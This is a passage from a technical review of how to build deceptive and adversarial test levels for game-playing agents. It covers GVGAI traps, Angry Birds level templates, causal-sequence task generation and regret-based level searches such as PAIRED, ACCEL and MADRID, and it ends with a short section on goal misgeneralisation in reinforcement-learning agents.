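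The win rates also combine levels with and without traps. Ten of the 25 levels are teaching levels from the generality sequences and contain no trap. No agent won on SolarFox, so all of Number27's 13 wins came from the other four games, which have eight teaching levels and twelve levels with traps. Number27 may have won all eight teaching levels and only five of the twelve with traps. The teaching levels could have served as a rough control, but Zafar and colleagues did not publish results for individual levels.

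The listed weaknesses rest on even less evidence. Each agent played five greedy levels, one per game, and no agent won the SolarFox level. Nine of the ten agents are listed as weak to greed. They may all be greedy, or the greedy layout may be the hardest of the three.

Scores and wins also rank the agents differently. NovelTS had the highest average score but only 7 wins. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) notes that an agent in Zelda can score well without winning if it kills monsters and neglects the key. Without a stated criterion for success, readers cannot tell which ranking better reflects resistance to the traps.

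### Deceptive, crowded or impossible

The gap in the method is clearest in SolarFox, where all ten agents lost every level, including the two teaching levels. The teaching levels have no trap, so deception cannot explain those losses, and it may not explain the others either.

SolarFox itself may explain part of the failure. The ship is always moving, and hitting a wall or a flame loses the game, so a crowded grid is dangerous wherever the objects are. Green, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games*, chose SolarFox as one of four games that Monte Carlo tree search plays particularly badly. But Zelda was another of the four, and most of Zafar and colleagues' agents did well at it. Green and colleagues also raised their agent's win rate on SolarFox by rewarding it for the actions needed to win, so planning agents are not bound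 to fail at the game. Running the same ten agents on ordinary SolarFox levels would have shown how much of the failure was due to the generated levels.

Some of the levels may have been impossible to win. Zafar and colleagues do not report storing solutions or checking that their levels could be solved. The framework requires only that a level contain exactly one avatar and no undefined characters. These requirements allow a Zelda level without a key, which cannot be won, and one of the framework's own rule-based generators produced such a level. Khalifa and colleagues thought it looked better than a randomly filled level.

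The problem is less obvious in Catapults, where the avatar cannot step on water and each catapult works only once. A level can have an avatar, an exit and plenty of catapults and still be impossible to win because one catapult is a square out of place. Sorting objects by type does not reveal this, because winning depends on the order in which the player uses the catapults.

People's preferences are not a reliable check either. At the 2016 level-generation competition, conference visitors most often chose levels by Easablade, a rule-based generator, and it won. Yet Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that most of its levels were either unbeatable or easy compared with its rivals' levels.

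Agents won some of Zafar and colleagues' levels, so those levels were certainly solvable. Keeping only those would be an easy fix, but it would discard any solvable level that fooled all ten agents, which is the kind a tester most wants to find.

### When layout rules are enough

Layout rules are a good way to find out which games can hold a trap. A tester can generate a few levels for each of many games, play them by hand and drop the games that don't work. The rules can also supply starting levels for a slower generator. Khalifa and colleagues' search-based generator begins with rule-built levels, alters them, and treats a level as feasible only if, among other conditions, a strong planning agent wins it. In *Mech-Elites*, Charity, Green and colleagues also generate levels under playability constraints, for games that include Zelda and SolarFox.

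Layout rules can be enough for the final test if they guarantee a solution. For example, a DeceptiCoins generator might vary only the number of coins and the length of each path, always leave both paths open and add no enemies. The solution to every level is then to walk down the path with more coins, and swapping the two piles gives the control level. The generator doesn't need to store a solution for each level because the designer has worked out in advance what every permitted layout allows the player to do.

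Placing traps by layout rules is much harder in Angry Birds, where moving a block slightly can change the result of a shot. Gamage and colleagues therefore built their generator around simulated shots with recorded outcomes, and it outputs a solution with each level.

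## Assembling levels around a known solution

In its offline stage, the Angry Birds generator collects structures, shoots birds at each one and stores the results. In its online stage, a tester asks for a level of a given deception type, and the generator combines structures whose stored results suit that type. It also joins the stored shots into a solution for the new level. Starting from known shots is useful because an agent can vary its aim and tap time continuously, so finding a solution to a finished level may take a long search. A failed search also does not prove that the level is unsolvable.

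### Collecting structures and shooting at them

Gamage and colleagues' program cuts its structures out of levels from existing Angry Birds generators, though a tester could also supply handmade ones. A structure here is a group of objects that stays standing on its own. A level often has several, with pigs in and around them, so the program has to identify which objects belong together.

It starts from a support graph, which records what rests on what. The graph has an arrow from object A to object B if A's bottom edge rests on B's top edge. Every object along the arrows leading down from A is a supporter of A. The program then repeats four steps:

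1. Take the highest object left in the level, together with all its supporters.
2. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that encloses them (the bounding box).
3. Add every other object in the box, and redraw the box around the enlarged group.
4. When the box stops growing, save the group as a structure, remove it from the level and start again.

Suppose a wooden block sits on a plank, and the plank rests on two pillars and sticks out past the right-hand one. The support graph links these four objects. It leaves out a pig standing on the ground between the pillars because nothing rests on the pig, but the box around the four objects contains it, so the program adds it. A low slab lies partly under the overhanging end of the plank, with another pig on its far end. The program adds the slab, extends the box to the right to fit it, and then adds the second pig, which is now inside the box. The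 next pass adds nothing, so the program saves a structure of seven objects.

The published pseudocode adds the objects "inside" the box, which must include objects that are only partly inside, because otherwise the box could never grow. The method may also merge two towers that stand close together, but this is harmless because the merged structure is still stable.

The program then plays against each structure separately, using four tactics from earlier competition agents. It shoots birds without special powers at pigs, TNT and any blocks they can reach, and it shoots birds with special powers at pigs, tapping at various times. Each tactic has several versions, which differ in target order, shooting angle or tap time. Gamage and colleagues call each version a strategy, meaning a specific sequence of release points and tap times, and they try the same set on every structure.

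As described, the four tactics never include aiming a bird with a special power at a block or at TNT. The program could therefore miss that a black bird exploding against a supporting pillar kills every pig in the structure. This matters later because some templates need structures for which only one strategy works.

For each shot, the program stores four sets of data:

- the number of objects in the structure and the size of its bounding box before the shot;
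- the strength and location of the force on the structure;
- the position and speed of any object that leaves the original bounding box;
- the number of objects and the size of the box once everything has stopped moving.

If these records show that the box is much lower after a shot, the structure has collapsed and no longer blocks the view of whatever stands behind it. If they show that a stone ball left the box at speed, the structure can serve as a launcher.

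Gamage and colleagues used a physics simulator for this stage because faster methods, which reason about shapes and positions without simulating motion, had proved unreliable on large structures. Even with the simulator running at 50 times normal speed, the program took 85.71 seconds on average to test one structure with ten strategies.

### The outperforming solution strategy

Four of the six deception types depend on what Gamage and colleagues call the outperforming solution strategy, or OSS. This is the strategy that needs fewer birds than any other strategy tested to kill all the pigs in a structure. If two strategies tie for the fewest birds, the structure has no OSS.

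Suppose three of the ten strategies clear a structure. A low shot at the left-hand pig does it with one bird, a shot at some TNT followed by a shot at a pig takes two, and a series of shots at blocks takes three. The low shot is then the OSS. If the generator puts this structure in a level and provides one bird, only the low shot will win. Now suppose a high lob at the same pig also clears the structure with one bird. There is no longer an OSS, and the generator can't force the player to use the low shot by limiting the birds. It could block the low shot with an obstacle, but the player would use the lob.

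The OSS therefore gives the generator a solution to record, the number and type of birds to provide, and a specific shot to block or replace. Limiting the birds also helps rule out cruder tactics.

An OSS is unique only among the strategies tested, and ten strategies cover very little of a continuous range of shots. Requiring a unique solution may also favour structures that need one exact shot, because a structure that collapses easily will probably be cleared by a slightly higher or lower shot too, and is then excluded for having a tie. Structures that need an exact shot are also more likely to behave differently when the generator moves them.

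### Putting one structure in front of another

The generator follows a template for each deception type. A template states what the chosen structures must be able to do, according to their records, and how to place them.

The template for rolling or falling objects uses a sender, which releases an object when a bird hits it, and a receiver, which contains pigs and has an OSS. The generator looks up where the released object goes and how the OSS hits the receiver, then places the two structures so that the object makes a hit that a bird would otherwise make. For example, if a bird could bring down the receiver by striking its top left block, the generator puts the receiver where the sender's stone ball will strike that block. The placement must also stop the bird from making the original shot directly. The generator checks that the birds can reach their targets, and if they can't, it tries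 another placement, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The template for clearing paths places an obstacle in the way of another structure's OSS, so the player has to knock down the obstacle before making that shot. Gamage and colleagues choose obstacles that collapse only under a specific strategy, so that an agent is unlikely to clear the path by accident while aiming at something else.

The clearing-paths template can give the player enough birds to win without clearing the path. Suppose all the birds are of the same type, and the obstacle takes one to knock down, the OSS behind it takes one, and the next-best strategy takes two. The player gets two birds, so an agent could ignore the obstacle and use both on the next-best strategy, perhaps by lobbing them over the top. The published pseudocode does not check for this. A tester could prevent it by accepting only structures whose next-best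 strategy needs more birds than the obstacle and the OSS combined, or by making sure that the obstacle blocks the other strategies too. When Gamage and colleagues tried other strategies on the finished levels of this type, about a tenth succeeded on average, though the extra route may not be the reason.

The rolling template avoids this problem. A bird shot at the sender replaces one shot at the receiver, so the total number of birds stays the same and the next-best strategy is still at least one bird short.

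### Matching birds and tap times to structures

The template for entity strength compares how many birds of each type a structure takes. The figures below are made up.

| | Blue birds needed | Yellow birds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ice structure | 1 | 2 |
| Wooden structure | 2 | 1 |

The generator provides one blue bird and one yellow bird. A player wins by using the blue bird on the ice and the yellow bird on the wood. An agent that always shoots at the nearest structure may do the reverse, which leaves pigs in both structures.

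In general, the template requires that the ice structure need fewer blue birds than the wooden one, and that the wooden structure need fewer yellow birds than the ice one. Because the player has exactly as many birds as the correct pairing needs, these two conditions guarantee that using all the blue birds on the wood and all the yellow birds on the ice will fail. They don't rule out mixing bird types on one structure when several birds are available, such as two blue birds and one yellow. The program tests structures with each bird type separately, so its records may not show whether a mixture works.

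The template for non-fixed tap time also does not use the OSS. It pairs two structures, each of which falls only if the agent taps the bird at a particular point in its flight, and that point must be different for each structure. One might need a tap at 60% of the bird's path and the other a tap at 85%. With only one structure, an agent that always tapped at 85% could solve the level by luck.

The template lets the two structures require different types of bird. An agent with one fixed tap time for blue birds and another for yellow ones could then solve the level without judging either shot. A stricter version would require the same type of bird for both structures. The tap times should also be far apart, since an agent that always taps at 81% may be close enough for targets that need 80% and 82%.

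### When the best shot loses the level

The template for non-greedy actions pairs an easy structure with many pigs and a harder one with few. The OSSs for the two structures must use different types of bird. The generator then puts the bird for the harder structure first in the fixed order.

Suppose the easy structure has three pigs and falls to one yellow bird, while the hard structure has one pig and falls only to one black bird. The player gets the black bird and then the yellow one. The black bird can't kill all three pigs in the easy structure with one shot, because the structure would then have two one-bird solutions and no OSS. But it could kill two of them. If the yellow bird has no effect on the hard structure, the possible kills are:

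| Bird | Pigs killed at the easy structure | Pigs killed at the hard structure |
|---|---|---|
| Black, first | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow, second | 3, or any that remain | 0 |

An agent that tries to kill as many pigs as possible with each bird sends the black bird to the easy structure, where it kills two pigs instead of one. One pig is then left at each structure, and the agent has only a yellow bird. The yellow bird can kill the pig in the easy structure but not the one in the hard structure, so the agent loses after killing three of the four pigs. A player who plans for both birds uses the black bird on the single pig in the hard structure and the yellow bird on the other three.

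The agent fails because it ranks the first shot before considering the second, not because there are too many plans to examine. There are only four ways to assign two birds to two structures. An agent that predicts the results correctly and plans both shots together will find the solution.

In this example, the trap depends on the black bird killing at least two pigs in the easy structure. If it killed none, a greedy agent would send it to the hard structure and win by following its usual rule. If it killed one, the two targets would tie and the result would depend on how the agent breaks ties. The published template checks which structure is easier and which birds the OSSs use, but not how many pigs the first bird would kill at the easy structure. A tester who reuses the template should add this check.

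The requirement for an OSS is also stricter than necessary for the trap. If the black bird could kill all three pigs, the bait would be better, and the player would still have to save the black bird for the hard structure, where nothing else works. The template would reject this pair of structures even though it makes a stronger test.

Reversing the order of the birds gives a control level. With the yellow bird first, the greedy choice is to kill the three pigs, which leaves the black bird for the last pig. The structures, their positions and the shots in the solution stay the same. If an agent won with the yellow bird first and lost with the black bird first, that would be good evidence that the agent is greedy. Gamage and colleagues did not publish such pairs of levels.

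### TNT as a tool and as a distraction

The TNT category has two templates. The simpler one uses a single structure whose OSS involves hitting TNT. The generator puts the structure in a level and provides the birds that the OSS needs. An agent that aims only at pigs will need more birds than it has, because every tested strategy that did not hit the TNT used more birds than the OSS.

The other template adds a distracting structure that contains TNT but no pigs. The pigs are in a separate structure, and the player gets only enough birds for that structure's OSS. An agent that shoots at the TNT wastes a bird and can't complete the solution. The template works only if the explosion doesn't reach the pigs, so the two structures must be far enough apart. An easy way to make a control level is to replace the TNT with ordinary blocks.

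### Running costs and solutions that stop working

Once the records exist, the generator makes a level in 2.64 seconds on average and takes another 9.01 seconds to validate it, or 11.65 seconds in all, on the desktop computer Gamage and colleagues used. Testing the structures is slower, but each one needs testing only once.

Testing 200 structures at 85.71 seconds each takes a little under five hours. Those structures can form 39,800 ordered pairs, since either structure in a pair can take a given role, such as obstacle or obstructed. Testing every pair as a separate level with the same ten strategies would take more than 39 days, even if each test took no longer than testing one structure. Most pairs will not fit any template, and the generator can use the records to reject those without simulating them.

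The saving makes intended solutions less reliable, because the program records each shot with the structure in one place and the generator may put the structure somewhere else. Gamage and colleagues say this difference in location is the usual reason an intended solution fails.

Moving a structure changes the angle at which a bird hits it. A bird launched from a fully stretched slingshot always starts at the same speed. Ignoring the slingshot's height, it lands at distance *d* if its launch angle θ satisfies sin 2θ = *d*/*R*, where *R* is its maximum range, and it comes down at the same angle. For a structure at half the maximum range, the low shot has an angle of 15°. If the generator moves the structure to 80% of the maximum range, the angle rises to about 27°. The bird still hits the same block, but its sideways speed is 7% lower and its downward speed 73% higher, so a shot that used to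 topple the tower may now only press down on it.

Moving a structure up has a similar effect. The bird reaches a platform whose height is a tenth of the greatest distance with 20% less energy, which may be too little to kill a pig or break a block. Tap times can also become wrong. Gamage and colleagues give the tap in their published examples as a percentage of the bird's path. A tap at 85% comes 15 units before the end of a 100-unit path but 24 units before the end of a 160-unit path. A yellow bird would then accelerate earlier and fly differently from there.

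The reachability check catches none of this, since it only establishes that a bird can get to its target. The generator therefore ends with a validation step. It runs the level for two seconds and checks each object's speed to make sure nothing is falling over. Then it plays the intended solution. When Gamage and colleagues switched this step off, the solution failed on 5% to 19% of levels, depending on the deception type.

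Validation confirms the intended solution but does not rerun the strategies that failed during the offline stage, and their results may also change when a structure is moved. A shot that did nothing at the original distance might bring the structure down at the new one, so a valid level could have an easy solution that avoids the trap. A tester could reduce both problems by testing each structure at several distances and keeping only those with the same OSS at each. With three distances, the test would take a little over four minutes per structure instead of 85.71 seconds. The tester could instead run the full set of strategies again on each finished level, which takes longer online but also includes the effects of one structure on the other.

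### Starting from a chain of events

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Based Task Generation through Causal Sequence of Physical Interactions*, start from the solution instead of recording what existing structures do and looking for a use for them. The designer writes down what should happen in the solution, and the generator builds a level where it does. Gamage and colleagues argue that labels such as "stacking" or "dropping objects", common in tests of physical reasoning, don't clearly identify which physical events a task requires. The same criticism applies to "rolling or falling objects", one of the categories of Stephenson and Renz.

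A designer describes a level by a sequence of interactions and a set of restrictions. The possible interactions are hitting, rolling, falling, sliding, bouncing and destroying. In slightly simplified notation, the rolling scenario looks like this:

```
Sequence:      hit(bird, ball, from left)
             > roll(ball, surface, to right)
             > hit(ball, pig, from left)
             > destroy(ball, pig)

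Restrictions:  cannotHit(bird, pig, from any side)
               cannotFall(ball)
```

The bird has to set the ball rolling, and the ball has to kill the pig. The restriction on the bird prevents the obvious alternative of shooting the pig. The restriction on the ball means that it must not drop off an edge during the solution, which distinguishes rolling from falling. The ball can still fall if the player does something else.

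The published set has 16 scenarios. In three of them, the bird hits the pig directly, although in two of these the hit must not come from above or from the left. Four use rolling, falling, sliding or bouncing, and the other nine combine two or three such movements. The longest sequences have eight interactions. In one, the bird hits a ball, which rolls into a second ball, which rolls into a third, which rolls into the pig and destroys it.

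The generator first works out what the sequence implies about the layout. For the rolling scenario, the ball must begin towards the left of the surface, the pig must lie in the ball's path, and something must block the bird's path to the pig. The surfaces the ball crosses must touch so that it doesn't fall. The generator also adds a platform under any object that would otherwise drop when the level starts.

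The generator then makes these requirements more exact. "To the left" can mean directly left, above and to the left, or below and to the left. Three requirements with three options each give 27 combinations, so one scenario can produce many layouts. The generator picks a combination at random and separates its horizontal conditions from its vertical ones. To check whether the combination is possible, it draws arrows between points on the objects to show which must come first. If the arrows form a loop, the combination is impossible, as when A must be left of B, B left of C, and C left of A. If there are no loops, the generator solves the conditions to get starting positions. If every combination has a loop, it reports that the scenario can't be built.

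The generator refines the positions by simulating shots at a few points on the object that starts the sequence, such as its lower left, upper left and upper right corners. With the slingshot fully stretched, only two paths lead to each point, one low and one high, so three points require six shots. The generator records where the objects go and whether the pig loses all its health. If the pig isn't in the right place, the generator moves it to the position that lies on the most paths from the different shots, then checks that the other conditions still hold.

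Choosing the position that works for the most shots makes the solution tolerant of small errors in aim. The OSS tends to do the opposite, because a structure that falls to several equally good shots doesn't qualify. To prevent unintended solutions, the 2021 templates rely largely on giving the player too few birds for anything else, while the 2023 method blocks the bird's paths to the pig with platforms, which nothing in the game can move or destroy. With these platforms, a tester can allow several versions of the intended shot without also allowing a direct hit.

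But a platform can block only the bird's paths, and only those that the generator has found. A bird might still hit some other block that falls on the pig, and Gamage and colleagues found that a small share of shots at the wrong block did solve the level. The generator may make this more likely by placing a random number of extra objects in each level as distractions. Without them, an agent could learn to solve every level by shooting at the only block with a clear path to it, without working out what the block does next. As a last step, the generator plays the intended shot to confirm that the level can be solved.

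The method needs no offline stage. Generating a level took an average of 1.83 seconds with two interactions, 2.37 with four, 3.16 with six and 4.68 with eight. Each increase is larger than the one before, although Gamage and colleagues describe the growth as linear. The times varied a good deal between levels, so the exact shape of the growth is uncertain. Comparing these times with the 2021 generator's 11.65 seconds would be misleading, because the newer levels have no complex structures and run in a version of the game with adjusted physics.

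A causal sequence alone does not make a level deceptive. In the simplest scenario, the bird hits the pig and nothing prevents it, so the level is ordinary. The rolling scenario is deceptive for an agent that aims every bird at a pig, because that rule works on ordinary levels but fails here, where platforms block every direct path. Removing those platforms gives a control level with the same ball, pig and distractions, although the tester should check that a direct hit then kills the pig.

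The 2023 method can't replace all the older templates. It uses only red birds, which have no special power, and each level has one chain of events that begins with one shot. It therefore can't produce tests of tap time, bird strength or saving a bird for later. Testing those still requires the 2021 templates or a generator that can handle several connected sequences, which Gamage and colleagues leave to future work.

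### Breaking the chain

In *Physics-Based Novel Task Generation Through Disrupting and Constructing Causal Interactions* (2025), Gamage, Stephenson and Renz go further by changing how the objects behave. They add a novelty, something the agent has not met before, to each task. The novelty breaks the chain of events that would normally solve the task and creates a different chain that solves it. They demonstrate the method on 12 Angry Birds scenarios.

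In a made-up example, a ball normally rolls along a platform into a pig. The novelty makes balls of that kind float upwards when hit, so the ball now rises into a loose block, which falls on the pig. An agent that expects the ball to roll will choose a shot that used to work and will fail, but one that notices the change can aim to bring down the block.

The 2025 method requires that a level have a new solution and that the old one no longer work. If the old solution still worked, an agent could pass without noticing the novelty. Gamage, Stephenson and Renz measure "intended unsolvability" as well as intended solvability, presumably to check that a solution that ignores the novelty fails.

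These tasks resemble generality traps, because the agent relies on a rule about an object that has held until now, but they differ in what the player can know beforehand. In the non-greedy level, a player who knows the birds and materials can work out the solution before the first shot. When a ball behaves in a new way, even a careful player may have to see it happen first. Nagoda Gamage (2024), in *Content Generation for Open-World Physics-Based Environments*, separates the two for a similar reason, treating deceptive and causal-sequence tasks as tests of physical reasoning and novelty tasks as tests of adaptation. A tester who uses novelty tasks should therefore allow the agent several attempts and report the first separately, since a failure on it may show only that the agent had no way of knowing about the change.

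## Searching for levels that a particular agent fails

Layout rules and templates only work if the tester knows which heuristic to attack. A tester who doesn't know how an agent chooses its moves can instead search the possible levels for ones on which the agent does badly. There are far too many levels to try them all. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses mazes in which a level-building program places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on 169 free tiles. Once the agent and goal are in place, there are about 10⁴³ ways to arrange 50 walls. The result therefore depends heavily on how the search scores a level and how it picks the next one to try.

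Most of this research aims to train better agents on the levels that the search finds. The same methods can test an agent if the tester stops it from learning during the search.

### Why the lowest score is the wrong target

An agent's return on a level is the total reward it collects there. Searching for the level with the lowest return does not work, as three made-up mazes, scored from 0 to 1, illustrate.

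| Maze | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard for everyone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Revealing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A search for the lowest return picks the maze with the walled-off goal, where no player could do better. It also doesn't distinguish between the other two mazes. Regret is the best possible return minus the agent's return. A search for the highest regret therefore picks the revealing maze, and the unsolvable one has zero regret.

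Searches for low returns have gone wrong in this way. Dennis and colleagues found that a program rewarded for lowering the agent's return built mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, the program could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limit on how hard it could push, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the effect in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. When their search kept the levels with the lowest returns, in most runs about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes from their ordinary generator.

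A high-regret level meets two of the three conditions for a deceptive level, since some player can do well on it and this agent does not. High regret does not show the third, that the agent's usual rule works on comparable ordinary levels, because the agent may simply be bad at long mazes.

Regret can also be higher for a slow success than for a failure. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reaches the goal after *M* of *T* allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*, and one that never reaches it earns nothing. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that takes 230 steps to solve a maze with a 15-step solution has a regret of 0.77, but if it never solves a maze with a 70-step solution, its regret there is only 0.75. Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent with the lowest possible worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some agent can do so and that the gap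 between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. Their maze reward does not meet the second condition, because successes range from 0.1 to nearly 1 and the worst success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. A tester who cares only about failures should score every success as 1 and every failure as 0.

### Estimating the best possible return

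To calculate regret, the tester needs to know how well the best player would do. In a small game, a program can work this out exactly. For a maze with one piece of cheese, it only has to find the shortest path. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also wrote a solver for Keys and Chests, a game in which the mouse needs a key for each chest it opens. With three keys and ten chests, the solver compares 21,600 possible orders of collection, using the shortest path between each pair of objects. With ten of each, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ orders, so exact solvers soon become impractical. Where an exact solver exists, it can also give the tester the best route to use as the intended solution.

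A solver may have information that the agent can't see. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) gives the example of a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn, where the agent can't see which turn leads to the goal. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing averages 0, while a solver with access to the goal's location always earns 1, so the regret never falls to zero however much the agent learns. In the paper's experiment, an agent whose training levels were selected by exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes and then did poorly on actual mazes. A test should therefore measure regret against the best return that a player with the agent's own information could achieve. Otherwise the search will collect levels that are unfair instead of deceptive.

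### Using a second agent

Where no solver exists, the tester can compare the agent with another agent. PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, trains a level builder together with two agents that play the levels, called the protagonist and the antagonist. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The builder and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. The builder gains nothing from an unsolvable level because both agents fail. If the game also rewards speed, the builder does best with the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, because the antagonist finishes it quickly. Such levels would also help a tester, because an easy level that the agent fails is simpler to interpret than a complicated one.

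The method produced mazes with more structure than random placement did, and agents trained on them did better on mazes designed by people. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a builder that minimised their return and none for agents trained on random layouts. On another, called Maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none.

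A second agent is little help in finding weaknesses it shares with the target agent. In the earlier DeceptiCoins layout, the near path has two coins and the far path has five. If both agents look only five steps ahead, each collects two coins, so the estimated regret is zero and the search would discard a level it should find. This problem is especially likely when the two agents have the same design and training method.

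Luck causes the opposite error, making the estimated regret too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best result over several plays with the protagonist's average. Suppose the enemies in a level move at random, so that even the best player wins only half the time. If both agents play this well and each plays four times, the antagonist wins at least once with probability 15/16, while the protagonist's expected average is 1/2. The expected estimate is then 0.44, although the true regret is zero. Comparing the two agents' averages would remove this error.

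The level builder may also learn badly. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often ended up with simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) followed one such run in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The tracks became much simpler after about two million training steps. After five million, the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy, because it had met the wrong levels early in training.

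A protagonist that no longer learns cannot fall behind like this, but the builder can still settle on a narrow set of designs. It gets a reward only after finishing a maze, so it has trouble learning which walls mattered. Mediratta and colleagues added a bonus for varied choices to counter this. They also had the protagonist copy the antagonist's play, which may help in training but would not suit a test because it would change the agent being tested.

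### Using the agent's own best result

An estimate that needs less computation starts with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level. Jiang and colleagues subtract the return the agent now predicts for itself, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtract its current average return. Both versions pick out levels that the agent has solved at least once but does not solve reliably.

This estimate suits training, where an agent's early attempts sometimes succeed by accident. It is a poor choice for finding consistent mistakes in a finished agent, because it reveals less the more firmly the agent follows its heuristic. For example, an agent that always takes the near path in DeceptiCoins has a best and an average result of two coins, so its estimated regret is zero.

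The table shows how the estimates compare on that level, where the target agent always collects two coins and only coins count.

| Source of the best return | Best return found | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 5 | 3 |
| Second agent that looks twelve steps ahead | 5 | 3 |
| Second agent that looks five steps ahead | 2 | 0 |
| Target agent's own best result | 2 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues also describe an estimate that uses the predictions of future reward that many trained agents make at each step. The estimate is high when results are repeatedly better than predicted. Jiang and colleagues call it highly biased because the predictions depend on the agent's current way of playing, which may be poor. If an agent predicts two coins and gets two, the estimate is low, so it would also miss the DeceptiCoins trap.

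### Keeping and altering the best levels found

The level builder does not have to learn. Prioritized Level Replay, the method that Jiang and colleagues extend, takes levels from a random generator and stores those that score highest. During training, it sometimes tries a new level and sometimes replays a stored one. In the extended version, the agent learns only from replayed levels and plays new ones only so that they can be scored. Jiang and colleagues' theoretical reason for this is that learning from random levels can improve the agent's performance on unstructured layouts at the expense of its worst cases.

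Replay can select only from the levels the generator produces. A method called ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions if their estimated regret is high enough. In a maze, a change might add a wall, remove one or move the starting point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version stores 4,096 levels and makes 12 changes to a level at a time.

Altering the best levels works if a level that nearly defeats the agent tends to be close to one that does. Smoothness traps exploit the same assumption about plans, and it can fail for levels too. For instance, a maze may mislead an agent only when two particular walls are in place. If either wall alone has no effect on the agent's return, the search won't favor levels with just one of them. It helps to add some new random levels and to make several changes to a level at once.

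### Diverse failures in simulated football

A search that keeps only the levels with the highest regret may return hundreds of versions of one mistake. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, avoid this by storing levels in a grid, where each level competes only with others in its cell. Their method, MADRID, is designed for agents that have finished training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise treats MADRID as a way to diagnose agents, separate from methods that train them.

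The target was TiZero, an agent trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. A level sets the starting positions of the ball and 20 players, since the game controls the goalkeepers. Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 cells and grouped levels by the cell where the ball starts. They compared TiZero with 51 other agents (48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots supplied with the game). The grid stores one level for each pairing of cell and comparison agent, so it holds up to 8,160 levels.

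MADRID first fills part of the grid with random levels, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored level and its comparison player.
2. Shift the ball and the players by small random amounts.
3. Let the comparison player play TiZero from the new positions, and let TiZero play itself from the same positions.
4. Score each match 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 if neither side scores, then subtract TiZero's score from the comparison player's.
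5. Average over four repetitions, and store the new level if its cell is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

Each match ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, whereas a full game lasts 3,000. Estimated regret is the comparison player's result minus TiZero's, which filters out positions that both would lose. For example, if the opponent starts with the ball in front of an open goal, TiZero and the comparison player both concede, and the estimated regret is zero.

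On about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a comparison player that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. The comparison players scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining matches had no goals. On random levels, the estimated regret was slightly below zero, as expected when TiZero is the stronger player. The 90% therefore reflects how well the search works and does not measure how often TiZero plays badly. A version that used the same grid but filled it only with new random levels did as well at first but then fell behind, which suggests that altering good levels helped the search.

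Chance probably inflates some of the regret estimates. Suppose that from some position both the comparison player and TiZero score in a quarter of matches and never concede. The true regret is zero, but in about one in 800 such levels, the comparison player will score in all four of its matches and TiZero in none, for an estimated regret of 1. A search that tries many levels and keeps those with the highest estimates will keep levels like these. A tester should replay every stored level with new random events and report only the new results.

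Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst levels and described TiZero's mistakes themselves, because the scores do not show them. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It tried to score from narrow angles when a short run towards the middle would have helped. It rarely passed to a better-placed teammate, although even the easy bot did so. Its players sprinted all the time, and its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk the ball past three of them and score.

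The slow-opponent weakness is close to a named heuristic, and a tester could check it directly by using the same starting positions with a sprinting opponent as a control level. If TiZero stopped the sprinter but not the walker, that would be good evidence that speed was the cause. The own goals are harder to explain because MADRID can place players anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that would almost never occur in a real match, and TiZero may have done badly only because these were unfamiliar. Starting the search from positions recorded in real matches and limiting how far it can move the players would reduce this problem.

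### Goals that coincide during training

Some agents fail because they have learned to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a side-scrolling game, the agent has to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right in the standard game, so an agent can earn every reward by learning to run to the right. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents still ran capably to the end of the level and often ignored the coin. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in new levels but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that coincided with the true goal during training.

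Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide levels by whether they can expose the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one best way of pursuing the proxy scores clearly below the maximum for the true goal. If a mouse's proxy is to go to the top left corner, a maze with cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes the maze distinguishing, but not if, for example, the mouse has to pass the cheese on its way to the corner. For an agent that follows the proxy, the two versions of the maze work well as a control level and a deceptive level.

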